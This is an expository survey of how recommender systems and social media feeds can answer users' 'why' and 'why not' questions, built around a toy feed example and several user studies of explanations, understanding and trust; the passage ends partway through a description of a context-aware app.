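A small invented feed shows how software can produce the two kinds of answer. It shows Ruth a post if the post qualifies by either of two routes:

- **Route A:** Ruth follows the account, and the post is at most 24 hours old.
- **Route B:** the topic score is over 0.7, and the usual watch time is over 10 seconds.

Ruth's brother tells her about a video of a man restoring a chair, which her feed left out. She doesn't follow the account, and the video is 30 hours old. Its topic score, an estimate of how well the subject matches her interests, is 0.8. Her usual watch time for posts of this kind is 6 seconds.

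In their 2009 paper, Lim, Dey and Avrahami described how to answer four kinds of question about a decision tree, a series of tests in which each result leads either to another test or to a final outcome. The toy feed is a decision tree. It first tests whether Ruth follows the account and, if she does, whether the post is recent enough. A post that passes both tests goes into the feed. Any other post must then pass both the topic score and watch time tests to go in.

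| Question | Procedure | Answer for the chair video |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the feed leave it out? | Retrace the tests that the post went through | "You don't follow the account. The topic score is over 0.7, but your usual watch time is not over 10 seconds." |
| Why didn't the feed show it? | Find the route to "show" with the fewest failed conditions, and report those | "Your usual watch time is not over 10 seconds." |
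| What if my usual watch time were 12 seconds? | Change the value and run the tree again | "The feed would show it." |
| How could a post like this get in? | List the conditions on the routes to "show" | "You follow the account and the post is at most 24 hours old, or the topic score is over 0.7 and your usual watch time is over 10 seconds." |

The why answer leaves out the video's age. Ruth doesn't follow the account, which rules out route A, so the feed goes on to the topic score without testing the age. If the programmer had put the age test first, the answer would have included the 30 hours and left out the fact that she doesn't follow the account. The feed would show the same posts either way, so this part of the explanation depends on an arbitrary choice of order. The answer also includes the topic score, which counted in the video's favor.

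The why-not answer depends on how many conditions the video fails on each route. It fails both conditions of route A, because Ruth doesn't follow the account and the video is too old. It fails only one condition of route B, so the fewest-differences rule selects route B, and Ruth learns that the problem is her watch time.

That is true, but it leaves out route A completely. Following the account wouldn't bring back the chair video, which is already 30 hours old. Ruth could check this with a what-if question, since the feed still leaves the video out when the follow is the only change. But following would bring in the account's next video while that one is fresh, and it takes one tap, whereas raising her usual watch time might take weeks of sitting through videos. The rule counts conditions without considering whether Ruth can change them or how much effort that would take.

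The count also ignores the size of each gap, so a watch time of 9.9 seconds and one of 0.1 seconds each count as one failure. It depends, too, on how the designer divides up the conditions. Suppose Ruth rarely finishes or replays such videos, and route B also required that she usually finish them and often replay them. The chair video would then fail three conditions of route B and two of route A, and the why-not answer would switch to route A, even though all three route B failures reflect her lack of interest in watching such videos. A better answer might give the nearest route and any other route that the user can act on.

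### When the two answers come apart

The toy feed has only two outcomes, so leaving a post out and not showing it are the same event. Let F mean that Ruth follows the account, R that the post is recent, T that the topic score is high enough and W that the watch time is long enough. The logic of the two outcomes is then:

shown = (F and R) or (T and W)

left out = (not F or not R) and (not T or not W)

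The second line negates the first. A complete explanation of the chair video's absence has to show that both routes failed. The short "why" and "why not" answers differ only because they use different parts of this logic. The "why" answer retraces one set of tests, and the "why not" answer identifies what is missing from one route.

This changes with a third outcome. Suppose the feed puts a post near the top if it qualifies by both routes, puts it further down if it qualifies by only one, and leaves it out if it qualifies by neither. Daniel's photos are 5 hours old, Ruth follows him, the topic score is 0.8 and the usual watch time is 6 seconds. The photos qualify by route A only, so the feed puts them further down.

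If Ruth asks why Daniel's photos are further down her feed rather than near the top, the answer is her watch time. If she asks why they are further down rather than missing, the answer is that she follows Daniel and the post is recent. "Why are they there?" could mean either question, so a designer who answers "because you follow Daniel" is correct but doesn't help someone who expected the photos at the top.

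Real feeds have far more than three possible outcomes because a post could take any of hundreds of positions, so Ruth couldn't work out the why-not answer from the reasons for everything she did see. *Why-Not Questions & Explanations for Collaborative Filtering* (Stratigi, Tzompanaki and Stefanidis, 2020) makes the same point about lists of recommendations. A user would have to work out how every item on the list differed from the missing one, which could be slow or even impossible.

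### Kinds of why-not question

Stratigi and colleagues classify why-not questions by whether the item is absent or ranked too low, whether the question is about one item or a group, and whether it stands alone or refers to an item that the system did recommend. They illustrate the eight resulting types with films.

| | One item | A group |
|---|---|---|
| Absent, alone | "Why isn't *Titanic* here?" | "Why are there no comedies?" |
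| Absent, relative to a shown item | "Why isn't *Titanic* here when *Up* is?" | "Why are there no thrillers when there are action films?" |
| Ranked too low, alone | "Why isn't *Titanic* first?" | "Why aren't the comedies higher?" |
| Ranked too low, relative to a shown item | "Why isn't *Titanic* above *Up*?" | "Why aren't the comedies above the dramas?" |

The paper is for engineers who need to debug a film recommender, not for people using a feed. It covers a method that predicts a person's ratings from those of users with similar tastes, called peers in the paper. But the same questions apply easily to feeds. A user might ask about one missing item ("Why aren't Daniel's photos here?") or a missing group ("Why do I never see posts from my running club?").

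A "why not" question about a group of items can have an answer that no single item would reveal. Stratigi and colleagues treat it as a set of questions about individual films and then summarize the results. For example, a user's peers might like comedies but have each rated a different one, so no comedy has enough support. If posts from Ruth's running club are missing from her feed, a low score may explain the absence of any one post, but the whole group may be missing because she muted the word "marathon."

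Questions that refer to a shown item have a clearer foil. Stratigi and colleagues call "why isn't this ranked higher?" vague, because the person asking doesn't say higher than what. They suggest either treating it as a question about an absent item or comparing the item with another on the list. For a question about two films, they work out an answer for each and combine them, as in "some of your peers like *Up* but dislike *Titanic*." Combining the answers is important. Miller criticizes systems that only give two complete explanations side by side, because the person then has to find the difference.

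The line between absent and ranked too low is sharp on a list of ten films and blurred on a feed. If Daniel's photos are 400th, Ruth will never reach them and will reasonably call them missing. She can't tell which type of question she is asking, so the system has to find out before it can answer. (How it might do so in a real recommender is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

### Contrastive, counterfactual and comparative explanations

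Several other kinds of explanation are easy to mistake for an answer to a why-not question. *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers use "comparative" and "contrastive" somewhat interchangeably, and reserves "contrastive" for questions about why a system put something in one category rather than another. Lipton's broader meaning is more useful here because his condition applies to two posts as well as two categories.

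A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For the chair video, "if your usual watch time were over 10 seconds, the feed would have shown it" is both counterfactual and contrastive, because watch time also kept the video off route B. Other counterfactuals are not contrastive. If Daniel's photos had been 25 hours old, the three-outcome feed would have left them out instead of putting them further down. That is a valid counterfactual about their position, but it doesn't help Ruth understand why they weren't at the top. A counterfactual answers a why-not question only if the change leads to the outcome the person asking had in mind.

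Even then, it may not identify what made the difference. If Ruth had blocked the man with the axe, his video would have disappeared and no longer ranked above Daniel's photos, but that doesn't explain why it ranked above them before.

In the scoring example, a contrastive explanation would be that the video ranked above the photos because the system predicted that Ruth was more likely to reply to it. A counterfactual explanation needs a threshold. With the other numbers unchanged, the video's score falls below 0.40 if the predicted chance of a reply drops from 4% to under 3.5%. The counterfactual also shows that a very small change would have been enough, which Ruth might find reassuring or alarming.

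Comparative explanations explain why one recommended item is ranked above another. Varasteh and colleagues use counterfactuals based on the user profile, the record of a user's activity that the recommender takes as input. Ruth's explanation might read, "The axe video is above Daniel's photos because you watched these three woodworking videos. Without them, the photos would be higher." Varasteh and colleagues want the set of videos to be as small as possible and the claim to hold when someone removes those videos and runs the recommender again.

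"Why is the axe video above Daniel's photos?" is the reverse of the question Stratigi and colleagues would phrase as "why aren't Daniel's photos above the axe video?" Both questions assume that the two posts were ranked, so answering them can't explain why photos are missing if a filter removed them before scoring.

People can naturally ask "why not?" to get reasons against a recommended item, but that is a different question. *Why should I not follow you?* (Polleti, de Souza and Cozman, 2020) presents a recommender that gives a reason to choose an item and a reason to reject it. In the paper's example, the Red Phone has a cutting-edge operating system, but the Green Phone has a longer-lasting battery. To find reasons against the Red Phone, the software collects reasons for the other phones and discards any that also apply to the Red Phone.

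Discarding what the options share resembles Lipton's advice, but it leaves a list of other phones' advantages, not causes of the recommendation. The software takes these advantages from a database of product facts without looking at how the recommender works. Battery life could be an excellent reason not to buy the Red Phone even if the recommender never used it. Likewise, "this video is twenty minutes long" might persuade Ruth to skip the axe video, but she still wouldn't know what happened to Daniel's photos.

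## Which answers improve understanding and trust?

An explanation can be true and answer exactly what Ruth asked without teaching her anything. In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami ran two experiments to find out which kinds of answer improve people's understanding of a system and trust in it. They tested 211 people online. The system was a small context-aware application with two possible outcomes, not a feed or other recommender.

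### Why answers beat why-not answers

Participants first studied 24 examples of the system at work, with or without explanations. The researchers then removed the explanations and tested what participants had learned, so nobody could score well just by reading an answer off the screen.

In the first experiment, 53 people learned about a device that detects whether someone is exercising. Most people already know roughly what exercise does to the body, so they can get some answers right by common sense. The second experiment, with 158 people, used three abstract inputs so that common sense wouldn't help. One group got no explanations, and each of the other four got answers to one kind of question: why, why not, how to or what if. The results for three of the groups follow.

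| Explanations | Correct test answers | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 80.0% | 3.26 |
| Why not | 74.2% | 3.0 |
| None | 61.7% | 2.46 |

Compared with people given no explanation, people given why explanations got a bit more than one extra question right in every six, and those given why-not explanations got one extra right in every eight. How-to explanations helped a little. What-if explanations did no better than no explanation, perhaps because they give an outcome without a reason, which is little more than adding another example to the 24 already shown.

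People who had studied why-not answers could predict the system's behavior nearly as well as those who had studied why answers, but they understood its rules less well. When they had to give reasons for the system's behavior, they included 0.79 correct rules per reason, compared with 1.19 for those who had studied why answers.

Lim and his coauthors thought that people in the why-not group had failed to combine two rules. In the toy feed, for example, videos that are more than a day old and from accounts Ruth doesn't follow can only get in by route B. When the feed shows her one, the why answer gives both conditions that it met, a topic score over 0.7 and a usual watch time over 10 seconds. When a video fails only one condition, the why-not answer gives only that condition. Ruth has to combine two such answers, one for each condition, to learn that a video needs both, and she could easily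 conclude that either would do.

The authors also blamed negative wording, which participants struggled with. "Your usual watch time is not over 10 seconds" is harder to read than "your usual watch time is 10 seconds or less."

Both problems look fixable. A designer can reword a negative, and a why-not answer could list every condition on the route and mark any that failed: "A video like this needs a topic score over 0.7, which it has, and a watch time over 10 seconds, which it doesn't." That answer would be longer, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would work. But the 2009 result is much stronger evidence against the short form of why-not answer tested than against answering why-not questions at all.

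### How far the 2009 result reaches

The inputs in the second experiment were abstract, so participants had no expectations for the system to violate and no reason to ask "why not?" They were given why-not answers anyway. Ruth has a particular omission in mind and needs the answer to fill one gap in what she knows, whereas the participants needed answers that would help them work out a general rule. The test measured how well they had learned that rule, which is a fair measure of understanding but not of whether an answer has settled someone's question. Lim and his coauthors acknowledge this and say that users may still prefer why-not answers in real use.

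There were also only two possible outcomes, so naming a foil added nothing to the question. A feed, by contrast, could put Daniel's post in any of hundreds of positions.

A rule with three inputs is also simple enough to learn in one sitting. After 24 why answers, a careful person could have worked out most of it. Ruth couldn't do the same for a neural network that has learned from thousands of signals, however many examples she saw, so why answers would probably help her less than the 18-point gain over no explanation suggests.

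The trust ratings are harder to interpret than the test scores. They rose along with understanding, perhaps because people trusted the system more when they understood it. Trust is warranted when it matches how well a system performs, but this system only turned abstract inputs into abstract outputs and had no real task on which to judge its performance. There was therefore no right amount of trust to compare the ratings with. Testing whether explanations produce warranted trust requires including a system that deserves less trust and checking that people trust it less.

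### When the system is unsure

Lim and Dey came closer to such a test in 2011, again with context-aware applications. In a large controlled study, they used one application that responded to location and another that responded to sound, and varied how certain each was and whether it behaved appropriately. Explanations improved people's impressions of a highly certain application, but worsened their impressions of one that behaved appropriately while displaying low certainty.

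The researchers called this effect harmful. It certainly harms the application's reputation, but whether it harms the user depends on whether the displayed confidence is accurate. Suppose a phone silences itself because it calculates a 55% chance that its owner is in a meeting, and she is. If an explanation shows her that figure, the phone seems lucky rather than clever. If the figure is accurate, her lower opinion is warranted, because the phone will be wrong on nearly half of such occasions. But if phones like this are right 95% of the time when they display 55%, the figure is misleading and she has lost trust in something that works well.

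It is risky to show a system's certainty unless the figures are calibrated, meaning that things it gives a 55% chance happen about 55% of the time. Even calibrated figures can be a problem in feeds, where a post can rank first with a prediction as low as the axe video's 10% chance of a like. Someone who expects a confident system to give figures near 100% could mistake that prediction for a guess.

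### A music recommender that tells the whole truth

Unlike these two studies, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) involved a recommender. Kulesza's team built a working one for music to study how much of it an explanation should reveal. Each of 17 participants named five artists. The software searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening was most similar, and used their favorites to pick 20 more artists. A set of 100 decision trees then voted on which of those artists' songs the participant would like, and the top eight became a playlist.

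The researchers varied the soundness and completeness of the explanations. Soundness, which is close to faithfulness, is how truthful each part of an explanation is about the system. Completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. An explanation can have one without the other. "We chose this song because it is loud" is unsound if loudness was only one of seven features the system used. An accurate account of the song choice is still incomplete if it leaves out where the artists came from.

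| Version | People | Account of the song choice | What else it included | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | 4 | The real method, with sample trees | All 15 similar listeners, certainty, an overview of the process | Three of the top four scores |
| Medium on both | 5 | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 similar listeners, certainty | Mostly near the bottom |
| Sound, incomplete | 4 | The real method, with sample trees | 5 similar listeners | Among the worst |
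| Unsound, complete | 4 | A single feature, such as loudness | All 15 similar listeners, certainty, an overview of the process | Second-highest average |

(All four versions also listed the song features that the recommender could use.)

In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, a researcher asked participants after every song why the system had recommended it. The team subtracted each person's incorrect statements from their correct ones, scored a final questionnaire the same way, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. This measured what participants understood and revealed mistakes that a question like "do you feel you understand?" would have missed. Every participant at some point believed the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person read the complete list of inputs several times and still asked whether the computer used lyrics.

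The most detailed explanation did best, although the researchers had expected the medium version to do so, as a compromise between detail and simplicity. Only people who had read the most detailed version could correctly describe how the software chose songs. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People in the two groups with sound explanations studied the decision trees closely and had, on average, about twice as many questions and doubts as people in the other two groups. People seldom consulted the sheet that gave an overview of the process, but those who did were more likely to describe the process correctly than those who consulted any other sheet.

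Their trust was partly warranted. The trust score measured trust in the explanations, not the recommender, by combining people's ratings of how accurate and how complete the explanations were. Most people who had the sound and complete version correctly rated it highly. The three lowest scores came from the group with unsound explanations. One of its members, told yet again that loudness was the reason, said, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that." But this group also wrongly rated its explanations as incomplete. People seem to have formed one general opinion of an explanation and applied it to both questions, since their two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale.

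Kulesza and colleagues designed the single-feature version to resemble the short labels that recommenders commonly use, much as a film site might explain a recommendation by the film's genre. One such label may seem plausible, but participants who got this version saw one for song after song, and to some of them the explanations seemed clearly wrong.

With four or five people in each group, one unusually keen participant could have changed the ranking, and the paper presents the study as qualitative. The setting also favored long explanations, because participants had paper sheets in front of them and a researcher asking about every song, in sessions of up to two hours. Ruth, scrolling after work, would give an explanation a few seconds. Still, the two complete versions got the best ratings for benefit against effort, so participants found the length worthwhile. That fits the part of Lim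 and Dey's "valley of expectation" in which fuller explanations repair the disappointment that thin ones cause. The study can't confirm that thin explanations cause this disappointment in the first place, because every group got some explanation.

### Feeling informed

More recent experiments on recommenders have mostly asked people how well they understand, which is easier than testing them but can give a different result. Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, gave 66 people a book recommendation based on favorites they had picked, and showed each person three explanations of it: a sentence naming similar books, a network diagram linking books with readers in common, and a chart of how much each feature had counted.

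People preferred the diagram, which 29 of the 66 participants ranked first. How well people felt they understood the recommendation did not differ significantly between the three explanations, but the sentence scored higher than the diagram on objective understanding.

That measure was a weak test of understanding. Delarue and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with three statements about the recommendation, one of which was that the system had chosen the book because it was similar, in genre or author for instance, to their earlier choices. People shown the explanatory sentence had just read that reason. In the paper's example, the system recommends *Howl's Moving Castle*, a children's fantasy, because it is similar to *Atonement* and two crime novels. A reader who agrees that these books are alike in genre or author has remembered the explanation, and may have learned something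 false. The result does show that people's favorite format isn't reliably the one they take most from, but it doesn't establish whether the sentence improved anyone's mental model.

*Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (Černý, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations for a recommender that predicts where a bank's customers will shop, so that the bank can offer them cashback. For each suggested shop, the software searched for a small set of other shops whose removal from the customer's history would have moved the suggestion down the list. Twenty people each judged explanations of about 10 to 20 suggestions based on a year of their own card payments. On average, they rated the explanations above 4 out of 6 for making sense. At the end, most agreed, and none disagreed, that they now understood the recommendations better and considered them more reliable.

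This question measured felt understanding and mere trust together. The study didn't test what people had learned, and it had no group without explanations. People also couldn't check whether a counterfactual was true. Černý and colleagues compared five versions of their method, two of which guaranteed that removing the named shops would move the suggestion down by five places. The other three only guaranteed a lower score, which may not change the ranking if other shops' scores fall too. One of those three had the highest average rating. In separate tests on public data about books, films and businesses, making the change named in a score-based explanation left the item among the top recommendations around 30% of the time.

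The top-rated version also named the fewest shops, about three on average, and people said they liked short lists. One of the two guaranteed versions was rated nearly as highly, and the difference was not significant. Being brief and sensible evidently improves an explanation's ratings a lot when people cannot spot errors.

People did learn something from seeing the system's output, however. Several noticed that big supermarket chains ranked too high and often appeared in the explanations, even when they had hardly shopped there. They were right, because the recommender ignored how often a customer used each shop. Finding a real fault like this is better evidence that people understand a system than their agreeing that they do.

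*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) tested which of seven rated qualities, including completeness and understandability, best predicted people's overall satisfaction with a counterfactual explanation. The strongest predictors were trust and feasibility, meaning whether a person could make the suggested change. By the standard of feasibility, "follow the account" should satisfy Ruth more than "raise your usual watch time," even if both are equally true and clear.

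### Trust that an explanation hasn't earned

An explanation can raise trust through its style alone. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) reviews several recent experiments with recommenders. In one, with 97 people, Lubos and colleagues found that participants trusted explanations written by a large language model (an AI system that generates text) more than ones built from a template, and were more satisfied with them, because of their richer context and fluent prose. But a language model could write an equally pleasant paragraph about Ruth's love of old tools even if she was really shown a post because strangers tend to argue in the comments.

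Silva and colleagues tested film recommendations with 94 people, comparing generic explanations written by ChatGPT with personalized ones. Personalizing an explanation made it more persuasive when confidence was low, and made it seem more effective when the film was less relevant. This is worrying because viewers have the most reason to be skeptical in those cases. In Lim and Dey's 2011 study, disclosing low certainty made users think less of an application even when it had acted well. A company that compared the two approaches by trust ratings alone would choose personalized explanations, even though disclosing low certainty is more honest.

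An explanation can also lower trust by telling people something true about the system that they dislike. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* describes a study by Sun and colleagues in which 341 people evaluated a recommender of fitness plans. They trusted its recommendations less when the explanation revealed that it relied on what their friends on social media were doing, and they cited privacy and identity as reasons. They preferred recommendations based on their own behavior. If the explanation was accurate, their lower trust was a response to how the system works, unlike trust that comes from good prose, though it needn't mean that the fitness plans were bad. This finding is also the most likely to matter for social media feeds, because friends' behavior is an obvious thing for a feed to use and mention in its explanations.

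### Contrastive explanations with a good foil

None of these recommender studies compared why answers with why-not answers. The best recent evidence that contrastive explanations help people learn comes from *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024). Its 628 participants chose the best exercise for each of a series of fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was 62, wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, and liked indoor group activities. The AI recommended Pilates for her.

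Some participants got no help from the AI. Others saw its recommendation with a one-sided explanation that listed everything in favor of Pilates: the intensity suits Natalie, it builds muscle and flexibility, and people do it indoors in groups. A contrastive explanation began with resistance training, which many people would choose, and covered only how the two differ. Resistance training may build more muscle, but Pilates does more for flexibility. The software predicted this foil with a separate model trained on earlier people's choices, rather than asking participants for it.

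People who read contrastive explanations with a predicted foil became better at choosing exercises on their own than people who read one-sided explanations, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. Participants whose explanations used a randomly chosen foil learned less than those who saw predicted foils, but the difference was only marginally significant, so the evidence that the quality of the foil is what mattered is weaker.

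This differs from the 2009 result, in which why-not answers taught people less than why answers, but the explanations were also quite different. The 2009 why-not answers gave the condition that had failed and left people to work out the rest, while Buçinca and colleagues named both options and explained what separated them. Their participants also had seven exercises to choose from instead of two outcomes, so the foil was informative. Contrast probably helps when there are several plausible alternatives and the explanation covers both sides of the comparison, though no single experiment has varied both factors.

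It also matters that people got better at choosing exercises, which is knowledge about exercise. An expert in the field had helped design the rule for scoring exercises, so learning to choose well came close to learning how the AI scores them. But on a feed, an explanation might teach Ruth exactly why the axe video outscored Daniel's photos without making her any better at deciding what to watch.

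*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) also examines trust. These agents are programs that choose actions by reasoning from beliefs, desires and intentions, so like MYCIN, they can report their reasons in readable form. When asked why it fetched its own staff card on the way to get coffee, the paper's example agent gives six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. When asked why it fetched its own card rather than borrowing one, it gives two reasons, that it had a card and that it preferred using its own. The software leaves out anything that doesn't distinguish what the agent did (the fact) from the alternative in the question (the foil).

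In the experiment, people read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in three situations each, with full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone on a five-point scale. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read none.

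This study measured only how well participants felt they understood, using one question in each of six situations. The contrastive group reported better understanding in just one of them. Winikoff also reports an earlier experiment on self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with why explanations, but made people better at judging who was accountable for a collision or near miss. That skill is useful for social media feeds too, since Ruth's question about Daniel's photos is partly about whether he, she or Facebook is responsible for their absence.

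The trust results need some caution. Winikoff analyzed 104 of the 161 responses. Winikoff excluded 30 people for failing at least one attention check, which is normal, but excluded another 27 because their answers to a short question about trust didn't match their answers to a longer set. Trust was the main outcome, so this second exclusion could have affected the comparison. The result for the drone was also close to the threshold of significance (p = 0.042). The robot and drone behaved sensibly throughout, so we can't tell whether contrastive explanations would lower trust in a machine that behaved badly or make its bad decisions sound reasonable too.

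One of the pancake scenarios shows how a contrastive explanation can go wrong. A robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the software explained why it had done this rather than toss the pancake in the air. The explanation omitted that the pancake had to be ready, because that reason applied to both actions. People significantly preferred the full explanation, probably because few of them had been wondering about tossing. A feed that guessed Ruth's foil could make the same mistake by explaining why it showed her an axe video rather than a chair video.

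Winikoff recommends letting people name the foil themselves. Buçinca and colleagues tested a similar approach by requiring one group to choose an exercise before the AI responded, then using that choice as the foil. People in this group learned about as much as those who got a predicted foil, but felt less competent and less in control. The researchers had suspected that an AI commenting on each decision afterwards would seem like a micromanager. Someone who asks a feed "why not Daniel's photos?" also names a foil, but does so voluntarily, and is asking the system to explain its own decision instead of hearing it criticize theirs.

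## What information does an answer need, and how can a system supply it on demand?

The platform needs facts to answer Ruth's question "why not Daniel's photos?", and other questions may need different facts. Some come from the user log, the platform's record of what Ruth has viewed, liked, followed and searched for. Others describe how the feed works in general and improve her mental model. The rest are contextual, such as the time, her location and device, what is popular, and what other people are doing. A full answer may need all three kinds. The axe video might be in her feed because she watched a woodworking clip last week, because Facebook adds posts from accounts she doesn't follow, and because many people were sharing the video that evening.

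### What the user did

User-log information tells people which of their own actions counted. It answers "why" questions about personalized results and helps with questions about control, since Ruth can only undo the effect of a clip if she knows that the clip had one. It also exposes wrong inferences. If her brother watched the woodworking clip on her phone, "you watched this" is enough for her to see what happened. (The platform still has to compute which logged actions mattered, which is the subject of the next section.)

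An answer like this takes seconds to read, so its main drawback is the risk to privacy. The platform already holds the record, but an explanation shows part of it on a screen that other people may see. Ruth wouldn't want "because you searched for divorce lawyers" to appear above a post while she is showing a colleague a video.

The evidence on whether people want this information is mixed. Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler (2020), in *Exploring Mental Models for Transparent and Controllable Recommender Systems*, interviewed ten regular Netflix users. One particularly wanted to know how her recommendations related to her preferences. The researchers advise designers to make that link explicit.

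*Argumentative Explanations for Recommendations Based on Reviews* (Hernandez Bocanegra, 2022) studied a hotel recommender that inferred what mattered to users from how often they had mentioned each feature, such as cleanliness, in their own past reviews. Showing users these counts didn't improve their ratings of the system or its explanations. Users found the explanations easier to understand without the counts, and only a minority considered the counts useful.

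But those experiments used mock-ups, and the researchers hadn't asked participants for their preferences. The profile on the screen wasn't really theirs, so they had little reason to care about it. People choosing a hotel can also use other guests' opinions, which the participants found more useful. Ruth's own behavior, by contrast, is one of the few things about her feed that she can change.

### How the system works

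Mental-model information is a general description of what the system collects, what it predicts and how it sorts. It answers "how," input and output questions, and people who have learned it can work out some what-if answers themselves. It reveals nothing about any individual. Learning it takes effort, and people usually already have their own beliefs about the system.

Motahhare Eslami and colleagues documented many such beliefs in 2016, when they interviewed 40 Facebook users and identified ten folk theories of how the feed chose its posts. One theory was that Facebook shows people more from the friends they interact with, and another was that posts with many likes and comments reach more people. Participants who saw an interface with visible hints about the algorithm quickly developed theories, and people made plans based on their theories.

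The Netflix users in the study by Ngo and colleagues disagreed on many details but described the same four basic steps. Netflix collects data about the user, infers a profile from it, compares that profile with other people's or compares films with one another, and generates recommendations. An unemployed arts graduate and a computer science researcher both gave this account. However, the interviewers had asked which data Netflix uses and what happens to the data "in order to generate recommendations," so their questions already suggested a rough version of the steps.

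Participants guessed at the details of how Netflix chose its recommendations. One thought hers depended on what her Facebook friends had watched. Several misunderstood Netflix because they assumed it worked like Amazon, where "users who bought this also bought that" appears beside a product. Netflix mainly bases its lists on a person's whole profile. The Amazon model may also make people feel powerless, because they can't change what other customers bought. None of the ten participants was sure what Netflix's match score measured.

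Ngo and colleagues conclude that designers needn't explain every step and can build on the ones people already know. For example, Ruth probably doesn't know that a separate system picks posts by strangers, so Facebook could tell her that and skip "we collect data about you."

Some systems are much easier to form a correct mental model of than others. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, propose that people can predict what an algorithm will do if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

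- **Available:** the idea behind the ranking comes to mind easily. Likes do, because every post displays them, but the proportion of commas in a post's punctuation doesn't.
- **Compact:** people can treat it as a single idea. Likes, replies and shares combine naturally into "engagement," but likes, toxicity and recency don't combine into anything.
- **Aligned:** people and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. This fails if the algorithm makes many mistakes, or if people disagree with it about which posts are, say, funny.

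To test this, they randomly assigned 1,250 people in the United States to one of 25 ranking algorithms. Each person saw a feed of political posts from X, including some that the algorithm ranked very high and some that it ranked very low, but got no description of the ranking rule. Participants then practiced predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, with feedback after each attempt, and took a test without feedback. Guessing would score about 50%.

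People averaged 85% on the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the other twenty. The hardest of the five averaged 79.6%, still above the 61.6% average for the easiest of the other twenty. Meeting one or two of the conditions made no significant difference.

The complexity of a ranking algorithm had surprisingly little effect on whether people could predict its rankings. They could predict a ranking by severe toxicity, which came from a deep-learning model, but not a ranking by commas, which a programmer could write in a few lines of code.

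People tended to suspect the factors that were easiest to see. Among those whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% thought it used engagement, and 19% wrongly thought that posting time mattered. When practice questions contradicted a theory, more than 50 people added more factors to it. They often ended up with a list of factors, such as views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, but no rule for how they combined. Such a theory is hard to disprove because it predicts so little.

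Some people predicted well for the wrong reasons. Ranking the test posts by replies, retweets or views gave the same results as ranking them by likes, so someone with the wrong theory could predict just as well. One participant scored 87% by putting shorter posts first, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. A theory like this is good enough for predicting a feed but could mislead someone who tries to change it, because shortening a post wouldn't in itself bring more likes.

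Nobody told the participants the rule, so the experiment shows only what people can learn by watching a feed without an explanation. A one-sentence explanation, such as "this feed favors posts with commas," could probably fix a lack of availability. Making a feed compact is much harder. X's formula adds up fifteen predictions. Even if Ruth thought of them all as "engagement," she couldn't estimate her chance of lingering on a post the way the network does, so the formula would also fail on alignment.

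The test was also easier than predicting a real feed. Popowski and colleagues did not test personalized algorithms, and platforms use few of the algorithms they did test. They also had people compare posts from opposite ends of the ranking. Ruth would need to understand the algorithm much more precisely to predict whether Daniel's photos will rank third or fortieth.

### What else was going on

Someone comparing two occasions often needs contextual information. Suppose Ruth wants to know why she saw Daniel's posts last week but not today. Her habits and the ranking method may be the same, but today a dozen of her other friends came back from vacation and posted pictures. She can't know this unless the platform gives her that information.

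Facts about the time or Ruth's device are fairly harmless to disclose, but she may not be entitled to facts about other people. If Daniel shared the photos with a list that leaves her out, a truthful explanation would reveal a choice he may have wanted to keep private. Declining to answer would also reveal it if the platform declined only in such cases. To avoid this, the platform would have to give the same reply, such as "there are no new posts by Daniel that you can see," whether he had hidden the photos from her or never posted them.

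Even vague information about someone can lead others to guess what that person is doing. In *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (2011), Lim and Dey had people try Laksa, an app that uses a phone's sensors to show others whether the phone's owner is free to talk. One participant, who had to decide whether to contact an imaginary friend, learned that the friend's phone was lying flat and concluded that the friend was "probably sleeping or taking a nap or eating."

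### How a request becomes an answer

Laksa shows how software can answer many kinds of question on demand, although it isn't a recommender. It produced its explanations with the Intelligibility Toolkit, which Lim and Dey had presented in 2010 to save developers of context-aware applications from writing their own explanation code. The toolkit generates eight types of explanation and supports four kinds of model: rules, decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers (which combine separate clues) and hidden Markov models (which infer a sequence of hidden states, such as a person's activities, from a sequence of sensor readings).

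In another of the study's scenarios, a participant is looking for a book in a library when a coworker calls and her phone rings loudly. Laksa had mistakenly located her in a nearby office and listed her as available instead of semi-available. The table shows what she might learn from each type of explanation. The wording and some details are invented.

| Type | Explanation |
|---|---|
| What | "Coworkers see you as available." |
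| Certainty | "Your location could be off by 80 meters." |
| Inputs | "Place: office. Motion: standing. Ringer: normal. Caller: coworker." |
| Outputs | "You can be available, semi-available or unavailable." |
| Why | "No rule for the other two statuses applies." |
| Why not | "You would be semi-available if your place were the library, but it is the office." |
| How to | "You are semi-available to coworkers when your place is the library." |
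| What if | "If your place were the library, you would be semi-available." |

Suppose she asks the why-not question. Her request goes through four stages:

1. **Query.** She chooses the subject (availability), the type of question (why not) and the result she expected (semi-available). This gives the software both the fact and the foil.
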